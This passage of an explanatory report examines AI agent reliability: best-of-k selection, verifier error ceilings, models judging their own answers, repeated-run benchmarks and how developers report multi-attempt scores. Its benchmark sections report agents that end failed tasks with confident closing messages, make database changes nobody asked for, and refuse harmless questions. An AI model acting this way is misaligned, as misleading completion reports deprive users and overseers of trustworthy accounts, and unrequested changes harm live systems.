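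Di and colleagues' own method combines the two. It discards every answer that appears too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring answer among the rest. A high score on a rare answer is often a scoring error, so the frequency filter removes most of the answers that could be chosen because of such an error. If the cut-off is three quarters of the right answer's frequency p, and N is large enough, the loss is at most of the order of √(ε²/p), plus the scoring model's error on the right answer. This bound doesn't depend on N, so additional attempts don't weaken the guarantee. They also prove that no method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

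In experiments with Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, ranking tended to become less accurate as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 2,000, while the combined method kept its accuracy. On an easier set of 500 problems, ranking got 83.6% right and majority voting got 86.4%. The combined method got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off, so majority voting alone achieved most of its gain over ranking.

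The guarantee is limited for agents because it assumes a single right answer and needs software to recognise when two attempts give the same one. Comparing answers is easy when they are numbers but hard when they are code patches, which can be right in many forms. The method also can't find a right answer that is rarer than the cut-off. If an agent solves a task once in 5,000 attempts, a filter strict enough to remove most flukes would also remove the solution.

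### Errors that attempts and checks share

The ratio t/f determines how much a verifier helps, and checking each attempt twice can raise that ratio. In the example with p = 0.3, accepting an attempt only if it passes two independent checks would lower t to 0.81 and f to 0.01, raising accuracy from 79% to 97%. But if the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first, f stays at 0.1 and accuracy at 79%.

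Model judges are often closer to the second case. Iyengar analysed eight such judges on the mathematics set MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and the eight extra verdicts gained nothing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points of accuracy at 64 attempts.

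An agent and its verifier can also make the same errors, especially if both use the same model. A misreading that led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six small open models answering questions about medical images. When asked in a fresh session whether their own answers were right, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. At p = 0.3, a verifier with that f would raise accuracy only to 38%, even if it accepted every right answer.

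To see whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

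Larger models show a less uniform pattern. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own and each other's mathematical proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs than in those of the two stronger models. Using a different model as the verifier removes one source of shared errors, but a weak verifier may still miss a strong agent's mistakes.

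Switching models between attempts has a similar problem. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems that Iyengar studied. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

An operator with a fixed budget has to divide it among more attempts, other models and more checking. Iyengar's SPLIT method chooses the division using a pilot, typically 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks with known answers. It estimates how p, t and f vary from task to task and how strongly errors coincide, then calculates which division should give the most correct results. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight when it used a suitable model of the verifier's errors.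 Each fixed rule in the comparison, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

The best amount of checking changed with the number of attempts. An agent fixed 32.5% of the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified in one attempt. Discarding patches that a model judge scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT selected no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. It also showed that if the verifier only accepts or rejects, attempts after the first acceptance can't improve the result for that task. Stopping there saved 5 to 25% of the budget on CodeContests.

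These results come from replaying existing samples. The pilot needs an answer key, and an operator has to repeat it after changing the agent's model, because f depends on which mistakes the agent makes.

### Verifiers with no false positives

The ceiling disappears if f is zero. Every accepted result is then correct, and the chance of getting one within k attempts is 1 − (1 − pt)^k. This is the formula for pass@k with pt in place of p, so a verifier that misses some correct attempts only increases the number of attempts needed. On a hard task with p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing a correct result that the verifier accepts. If f is 0.1, an accepted result on the same task has only an 8% chance of being correct, however many attempts the agent makes.

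Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example of verifiers that escape the ceiling. These programs check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a proof that passes is a valid proof of the statement as written. Dorner and colleagues show that a scoring model can also escape the ceiling if some right attempts score higher than any wrong attempt could. A trial run cannot establish that a verifier will never accept a wrong attempt. Even if it rejects 1,000 wrong attempts in a row, its f could still be 0.1%, since a verifier with that f would do so 37% of the time. At p = 0.01, an f of 0.1% means that about one accepted result in ten is wrong.

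## Experiments that run the same task many times

Only repeated runs can show how much an agent's results vary on the same task. Several recent experiments build on τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k in 2024.

τ-bench turned out to have a faulty answer key. An audit in 2025 found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their study of reliability. Agents were much more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, but not reliably more consistent. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key fails an agent on every attempt. It lowers the success rate without making the results vary.

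### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, more than 180,000 attempts in all. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. The tasks are requests from customers, such as changing a booking or reporting an accident, and from employees, such as getting a new laptop or access to a system. The researchers, from Microsoft and several universities, modelled the tasks on confidential support cases but made up all the names and records. Each company has a policy manual of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, and the agent has 27 to 38 tools for reading and changing the company's records.

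Every attempt starts with the same database and the same opening message. The model GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee and reveals further facts only when the agent asks for them. Afterwards, software compares the database with the one correct end state, and the attempt fails if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. On 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel.

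In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to make changes. The policy required the agent to handle a change of access level as a new access request. The agent checked the employee's role and tried to grant the higher level, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel. The agent told the employee that they qualified but never resolved the error.

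The table shows how many of the 507 tasks six of the models solved every time, some of the time and never.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved in all 20 attempts | Solved in 1 to 19 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
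| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |

Of the invented agents A and B, GPT-5.4 is more like the one with a middling chance on every task, and GPT-6 Astra is more like the one that always succeeded or always failed at a given task. GPT-5.4 is 7 percentage points better on a single attempt. With 20 attempts and oracle selection, it solves 91% of the tasks, against 71% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time, and GPT-5.4 only 128. A company that can check results and discard the bad ones would do better with GPT-5.4. A company that wants to delegate some kinds of request without checking the results would find far more candidates with GPT-6 Astra.

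Kimi-K3, an open model, has one of the widest gaps between solving a task once and solving it every time. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model in the test, but solved only 13.4% every time. On the tasks where its results varied, it succeeded in about 55% of attempts. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in between 50% and 61% of attempts on the tasks where their own results varied.

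Li and colleagues publish somewhat higher pass^20 figures than these counts would give: 46.89% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.62% for GPT-5.4, 17.60% for Kimi-K3 and 11.75% for GPT-5.2, which solved only 8.7% of tasks in all 20 attempts. They use the plug-in estimate, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 about a third of the credit of a task with 20. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with a single failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53%, however, is 241 divided by 507, so it seems to be the strict count. The two models are therefore better compared on strict counts, where Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is larger than in the published figures.

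In 67% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed the database, received no error from its last tool call and finished with a normal closing message, so someone reading only the conversation would have had little reason to doubt the result. In 43% of the failed attempts, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. Such attempts violate two of the conditions for best-of-k, because the bad result is hard to recognise and would do harm on a live system.

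### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers measured consistency, how well agents handled broken tools and rephrased instructions, and whether agents' stated confidence matched their results, then averaged these measures into one reliability score.

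Over 24 months of model releases, that score rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more. The score's gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes stayed low for all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models' runs differ more because these models can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

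Part of the slow progress may come from their consistency formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeded five times or not at all, 0.36 if it succeeded four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeded two or three times. If an agent improves from a 10% to a 50% chance on every task, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.001% to 3%. A weak small model can also score well because it fails consistently.

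With only five attempts per task, this formula also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five attempts, so it scores 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0 where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use.

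Thinkingbox tests newer models, and its results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 of the tasks in all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 solved 241. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 solved 44, GPT-5.4 solved 128, GPT-5.6-sol solved 82 and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. GPT-5.4 had the best pass@1 of these four, even though GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were the only models tested that solved more than 128 tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra was also very consistent on the desktop tasks of *cua-speedrun*.

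The Thinkingbox results suggest that consistency can improve quickly and separately from average accuracy, though they come from one benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra's consistency includes 147 tasks that it failed all 20 times. They don't refute the Princeton finding, because the newest models in that study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Key Findings*, the summary on the Princeton team's online dashboard, calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k "substantial across all models", but it covers the same 24 months as the paper.

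### Three attempts at software engineering tasks

Best-of-k looks most practical in programming, but agents are inconsistent there too. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks that experienced engineers had written for 18 open-source projects. In 124 tasks the agent answers a question about how a program behaves, in 90 it writes tests, and in 70 it reorganises code without changing what the code does. Programs check the code, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges each attempt against criteria written by experts. An attempt must meet every mandatory criterion to pass.

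One question was about an email service that sometimes delivered replies to the wrong user. The reference answer required three demonstrations on the running program. GPT-5.4 completed two of the demonstrations by setting up a database, producing the error and tracing it through several messages. The attempt failed because it never did the third, which was to try a reply that matched no contact.

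| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal software | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

Scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3, much less than they would have if every task were equally hard. In that case, GPT-5.4 in Codex would have solved only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. It solved 29%, so those tasks must include many that it solves almost every time.

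The gap between two agents can again be larger or smaller on pass^3, which counts a task only if the agent solves it three times in a row, than on pass@1. Claude Opus 4.6 is 3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pass@1 and more than 8 points ahead on pass^3. GPT-5.4's pass@1 is 5.5 points higher with Codex than with the minimal software, which has fewer tools and lets the model do little but run commands, while its pass^3 is practically the same. Codex seems to have turned some failures into occasional successes without adding many tasks that the agent solves every time.

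Some failures recurred across attempts. In one task, agents had to replace an old two-step procedure in the testing tool k6 with a single function that returns a stored result when called again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the function but left the old code in place, and its function reran everything on each call. It failed the same hidden test on all three attempts, so another retry would probably not have helped.

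### Small changes in the question

Repeating an identical task shows how much an agent's results vary when the task stays the same, but real requests are rarely identical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested variation both across repeated attempts and across different versions of a question. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, within which the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture change, but the skill and the difficulty should stay the same. The 18 models answered each question six times without tools, so this is a test of models rather than agents.

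| Model | pass@1 | Same question right four times | Whole family right four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and an average of 86% in the last column, which requires 16 right answers, four to each of four questions. Most of the drop comes from adding the three variants, since asking the same question four times lowered their scores by less than 2 points.

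Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had just one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. A company that tests a request 20 times before handing it to a model therefore learns less than it might think about how the model will handle the next customer's slightly different version.

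The percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also didn't test whether one person would get all 16 answers right. Four people each answered only the first question of every family, and only once. Using pen and paper, they were right 91% of the time.

### Whether training and longer reasoning narrow the gap

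Li and colleagues also used Thinkingbox to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a single server. The model repeatedly attempted 187 tasks that are not in the benchmark, and the training reinforced what it did in the attempts that passed the database check. Its pass@1 on the 507 benchmark tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. The gain was largest on the bank tasks, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and smallest on the online shop tasks, from 64.0% to 67.9%. A cheaper form of training raised the pass@1 of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 5.7% to 13.3%.

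It is unclear whether the trained model also became more consistent, because the table of 20-attempt results covers only the 18 models without this training. The model was trained on tasks it solved only some of the time, roughly those with a success rate between 8% and 90%. Progress on such tasks can raise pass@1 a lot while barely changing pass^20. If pass@1 on a task rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is still below 0.1%.

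Other models with a similar pass@1 offer little guidance on how many tasks the trained model would solve every time. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra all have a pass@1 between 58% and 62%, but they solved 82, 102 and 231 tasks every time, respectively. The trained model's count could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. The training also used the same kind of simulated company as the test, so the gain might be smaller with a real company's systems.

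There is better evidence that longer reasoning makes models more reliable at things they can already do, at least on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low and high reasoning effort, which determines how much reasoning text a model writes before it answers. At either setting, nearly all models got at least one right answer in practically every family. With high effort, the share of families with 16 right answers rose from 74% to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 35% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

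More reasoning effort didn't help every model or on every kind of question. Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest effort than at low effort. For Gemini 4 Carbon, another of Google's models, the share rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on questions about what a picture shows. Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per answer at low effort and more than 6,600 at high effort, so if most of the work involves reading images, high effort uses far more tokens for little improvement. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found reasoning models more reliable than others in general, though their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

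### Errors that come from the test

All of these experiments reset everything before the next attempt, which a company cannot do with its live database. Many failed attempts in Thinkingbox left unwanted changes behind, so retries on a live system could go worse than you would expect from Thinkingbox's pass@20.

Requiring every attempt to succeed also magnifies small faults in the test. If errors by the simulated customer or the grader wrongly failed one attempt in 100, a perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% but a pass^20 of 82%. Rare failures by the model are magnified in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts at the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which cut its share of perfect families from 67.4% to 63.0%.

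The simulated users in Thinkingbox sometimes make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of the users' replies for invented or contradictory facts, and the models flagged 6.3%. People who reviewed a sample agreed with only about half of the flags, but they found no such errors in the sampled replies that the models had passed. The models flagged 1.7% of the replies when the agent was Claude Opus 5, 10.4% when it was GPT-5.4 and 23.9% when it was GPT-5.2.

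Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency could therefore come from its users. The sample had 1,000 of its conversations, with 53 flagged replies. If half of the flags are right, about one conversation in 40 contained an invented fact. In the worst case, these conversations were spread evenly over the tasks, and each one ruined an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. About 40% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 would always have solved would then show at least one failure in 20 attempts. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 gives less than 10%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many invented facts won't change the outcome, and an agent that asks unnecessary questions is partly responsible for the answers. But the difference between 128 and 241 tasks is not purely a difference between the two models.

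The simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones because they stay polite, stick to one goal and don't deliberately give a wrong order number. Real customers would probably vary more, so pass^20 with them could be lower.

Graders can also be inconsistent. When Raghavendra and colleagues had their judge repeat 510 decisions five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. But an answer to one of their questions about a program has to meet ten or eleven criteria on average. If the unstable decisions are spread evenly, about 8% of answers contain at least one, which can be enough to turn a pass into a failure on the next run. The judge also agreed well, but not perfectly, with people.

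Thinkingbox mostly avoids this problem by comparing databases, which gives the same result every time. But on 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't check what the agent told the user, so an agent that issued the right refund would pass even if it then told the customer that the company had refused the request. The method also needs exactly one correct end state, so Li and colleagues left out tasks with several defensible outcomes, such as complaints where staff have to decide what compensation is fair.

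## How many attempts lie behind published results

Developers usually announce a new model with benchmark scores, and a score can describe one attempt per task or the best of thousands. To interpret a score, readers need to know how many attempts were made at each task, who or what chose the winning attempt, what information was available for that choice, and how often a single attempt succeeded.

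### Codex and AlphaCode

In the 2021 Codex paper, Codex-S, a version with extra training on short functions, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but identifying it required the hidden unit tests. The paper also tried a rule that needs no tests, which was to keep the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, roughly the program most likely under the model, adjusted for length. This solved 44.5%, a gain of 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points between one sample and selection with the hidden tests. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs.

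Filtering samples with a few example tests works far better. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists Codex's results on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The middle column shows the results when software discarded the samples that failed the tests printed in the problem statement and then submitted one of the rest.

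| Level | One sample | One submission, filtered from 1,000 samples | All 1,000 samples submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

The filter closed 89%, 70% and 94% of the gap between one sample and oracle selection, while selecting by the model's own probabilities closed 17% on HumanEval. The benchmarks differ, and the hidden tests in APPS pass many wrong programs, but the difference is still large. A user can also run the tests in a problem statement, as the researchers did.

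AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind, took this approach much further, writing up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. Running them on the example tests eliminated about 99%, which could still leave thousands. A second model then generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, up to ten in total, starting with the largest group. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. The contest's hidden tests then determined whether any of the submissions was correct.

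On the validation set, which the researchers also used to tune the system, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems when it chose from a million samples and 21.0% when it chose from a thousand. On a separate test set, it solved 29.6% with a hundred thousand samples and 16.4% with a thousand. On the average problem, only 0.73% of the largest model's samples passed the example tests. A correct program has to pass those tests, so the model's pass@1, its success rate with a single sample, was at most 0.73%. The sampling settings favoured variety, so the model might have done better with settings meant for a single attempt.

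Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode in simulated runs of ten contests on Codeforces, a competition website, each with more than 5,000 participants. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In two further runs without the limit, it ranked in the top 48.8% and used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Using twelve times as many submissions per solved problem improved its rank by only about 5 percentage points, partly because contests penalise wrong submissions.

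People in these contests also learn from the hidden tests whether a submission is right, so the ranking is a fair comparison with them. But a programmer at work would have to choose from up to ten programs without such tests.

### From 50 submissions to 10,000

*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results with and without a contest's limit on submissions. The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, in which secondary-school students have ten hours to solve six problems worth 600 points in total. OpenAI's model wrote many programs for each problem, and software selected 50 to submit, the most allowed for human contestants. The selection was based on the public example tests, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring model. Under this limit, the model scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field.

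Fifty submissions per problem, picked at random, would have scored 156 points on average, so the selection method added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362 points, just enough for a gold medal. In that run, good programs were identified only by the official grader's scores. Even the 156 points are far from a single-attempt score, because the model still had 50 chances per problem to submit a good program.

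ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 François Chollet, who created the benchmark, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger number of samples roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles but took about 170 times as much computation.

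The benchmark allowed at most two answers per grid, and the o3 system had to choose them from its samples without seeing the solution. Its scores are therefore much closer to what a user would get than the olympiad score with 10,000 submissions. Chollet's report gave the sample counts but not how the system chose among the samples. Even the setting with fewer samples used six, so neither score shows how well a single sample would have done.

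### When the task has a visible score

Machine learning researchers can choose the best of several attempts using a measurement that anyone can repeat. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) built *RE-Bench* at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. In most of the tasks, both the agents and the human experts they were compared with could check their scores at any time. METR gave both sides a total time budget, which could cover several separate runs, and counted only the best run.

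With 2 hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The experts' 32-hour score was also a best-of-k result, drawn from several 8-hour attempts by different people.

Counting the best run is reasonable for these tasks, because an engineer who wants faster code can measure 16 versions and keep the fastest. The result is much weaker evidence about research in which nobody can score an idea within minutes, and it doesn't show what an engineer would get from a single run.

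### Two scores for the same model in 2025

By 2025, developers were selecting among several attempts by agents that repair real software. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from open-source projects. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a second, "high compute" score. To get this score, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests, and ranked the rest with a scoring model. It did not use the hidden grading tests to choose. On the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's systems, this method raised the score from 63.7% to 70.3%.

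Google (2025) disclosed in its methods notes for Gemini 2.5 Pro that its SWE-bench Verified setup drew several complete attempts and re-scored them using the model's own judgement. Google also explained why some competitors had two scores for the same test. For xAI's Grok models, the higher score came from a majority vote over 64 answers, and for Anthropic's models it came from parallel attempts with internal scoring.

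Anyone who read only the score table could therefore have compared one company's selected result with another's single attempt. In June 2025, Google's table for a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the two separately, with 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts. A gap of 7 or 8 points is larger than many of the leads companies advertise.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

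Scores are now normally based on single attempts. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that all Gemini scores are pass@1 unless marked otherwise. It defines a "single attempt" as one without majority voting or parallel computation. Google averages several trials on small benchmarks, which makes the pass@1 estimate more precise without raising it.

Anthropic's coding scores for Claude Fable 5 are also averages. Agentpedia, a reference site for developers, lists 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so 125 of the 2,500 attempts failed. If the same 25 tasks failed every time, a user could rely on the agent for the other 475. If each failure was on a different task, the agent solved only 375 tasks (75%) in all five trials. The results of the five trials would show which case is closer to the truth, so a developer could publish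 the share of tasks solved every time without running more trials.

GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 were very consistent on the repeated questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, but those questions are short, and results could vary much more on long agent tasks.

Some benchmark makers report error margins with single-attempt scores. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a pass@1 of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 is second with 45.3%, and the next three models have between 40.8% and 41.5%, each with a similar margin. Fable 5's lead is clear, but the order of the other four could easily change in another run.

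Averaging over trials and reporting margins of error also help show whether results from two setups agree. According to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's own test on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific investigations, and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which runs three trials per task. The standard errors in Anthropic's test were 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the two results are consistent.

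A pass@1 score can still involve selection, for example inside the product. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think uses the same pass@1 rule, but Deep Think is a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. A user who asks once gets that result, so pass@1 is the right name for the score. But comparing it with the score of a model that follows one line of reasoning isn't a comparison at equal compute.

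Developers may also try several settings before reporting a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 performed better at high effort than at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending machine business. High effort gave its best result, so a user who assumed that the most expensive setting was the best would get a worse one. If a developer tries several effort levels and reports the best score, it has used the scores to choose the setting.

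### Three kinds of headline result

| How the winner was chosen | Examples | What a user could get |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | Codex-S at 77.5%; OpenAI's 362 olympiad points | Many candidates, with no way to tell which is right |
| A verifier that works without the answer | Codex with example tests; Claude's "high compute" scores; Grok's majority votes; *RE-Bench* | About the reported result, at several times the cost, if the same verifier is available |
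| No selection between attempts | Fable 5 at 95.0%; Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass@1 scores | The reported success rate on similar tasks |

AlphaCode's contest results and OpenAI's 213 olympiad points combine the first two kinds. A verifier was used to narrow the candidates to 10 programs for AlphaCode and 50 for OpenAI, and the hidden tests then identified the correct one. The o3 score on ARC-AGI is also slightly mixed, because the benchmark gives credit if either of two submitted answers is correct. A user of the same system would have to choose between them.

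The second kind can be hard for customers to reproduce. A company can run its existing tests on several patches, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic then used an internal scoring model to rank the patches that passed. A customer who bought the same number of attempts and picked randomly among the passing patches might gain less than 6.6 points. Majority voting is easier to copy, but a vote over 64 answers costs 64 times as much as a single answer.

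### Whether the best of many attempts forecasts later scores

Supporters of best-of-k reporting usually argue that it shows what a model can achieve. This matters for some uses, such as mathematics when a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, or security when an attacker can keep trying. Supporters can also argue that it gives an early indication of what later models will do, because if a model sometimes finds a solution, further training can reinforce whatever worked, and a later model may find it on the first attempt.

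Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified provide a test, because later single-attempt figures exist.

| Model | One attempt | Best of several, without the hidden tests | A later Claude model with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 63.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% (Sonnet 4, May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 72.7% | 80.2% | 80.9% (Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 77.2% | 82.0% | 88.6% (Opus 4.8, by June 2026) |

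Each selected score roughly matched the single-attempt score reached three to nine months later. But single-attempt scores were rising so fast that they would soon have passed any figure 5 to 8 points higher. A stronger test would check whether the tasks the older model solved only occasionally are the ones the newer model solves regularly. The bugs and their fixes are also public, so later models' training data may include some of them.

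The delay was much longer for Codex, whose score took single-attempt models about two and a half years to match. In July 2021, Codex scored 77.5% on HumanEval with oracle selection, which used the hidden tests to choose among 100 samples per problem. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 scored 67% in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 84.9% in March 2024.

The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI was a poor guide to the product. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at medium effort. A product did reach a score as high as the preview's in December 2025, a year after the preview. GPT-5.2 Pro, which also spends extra computation on each answer, scored 90.5% at a cost of about $12 per puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,500 for the preview's 1,024 samples.

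Progress on the olympiad problems was faster. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 396 points on them with 50 submissions per problem, more than the earlier model scored with 10,000. OpenAI still chose those 50 from a larger pool of attempts, so this is not a single-attempt result either.

The forecast has so far failed on Thinkingbox's business tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of them at least once in 20 attempts, and its pass@1 was 65.4%. The later GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra both had a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4, so a company that expected the next model to solve 91% in one attempt would have been wrong by more than 25 points.

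## Experiments on picking the right attempt without the answer key

Several research groups have measured how much extra attempts help when a realistic verifier chooses among them. Most used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from open-source projects. An agent makes k separate attempts to fix each bug, a verifier that cannot see the hidden tests picks one of the patches, and the hidden tests then show whether that patch works.

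Researchers call the success rate of the picked patches best@k. They compare it with pass@1, the average result of a random pick, and with pass@k, the result of oracle selection. The *recovered share* is the part of the gap between those two that the verifier closes:

(best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

In one experiment, picking attempts at random repaired 22.6% of the faults, picking with the verifier repaired 40.6%, and oracle selection, which uses the hidden tests, repaired 51.4%. The verifier gained 18.0 of a possible 28.8 percentage points over random picking, or 63%. These figures count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests, although the tests accept some bad patches and reject some good ones.

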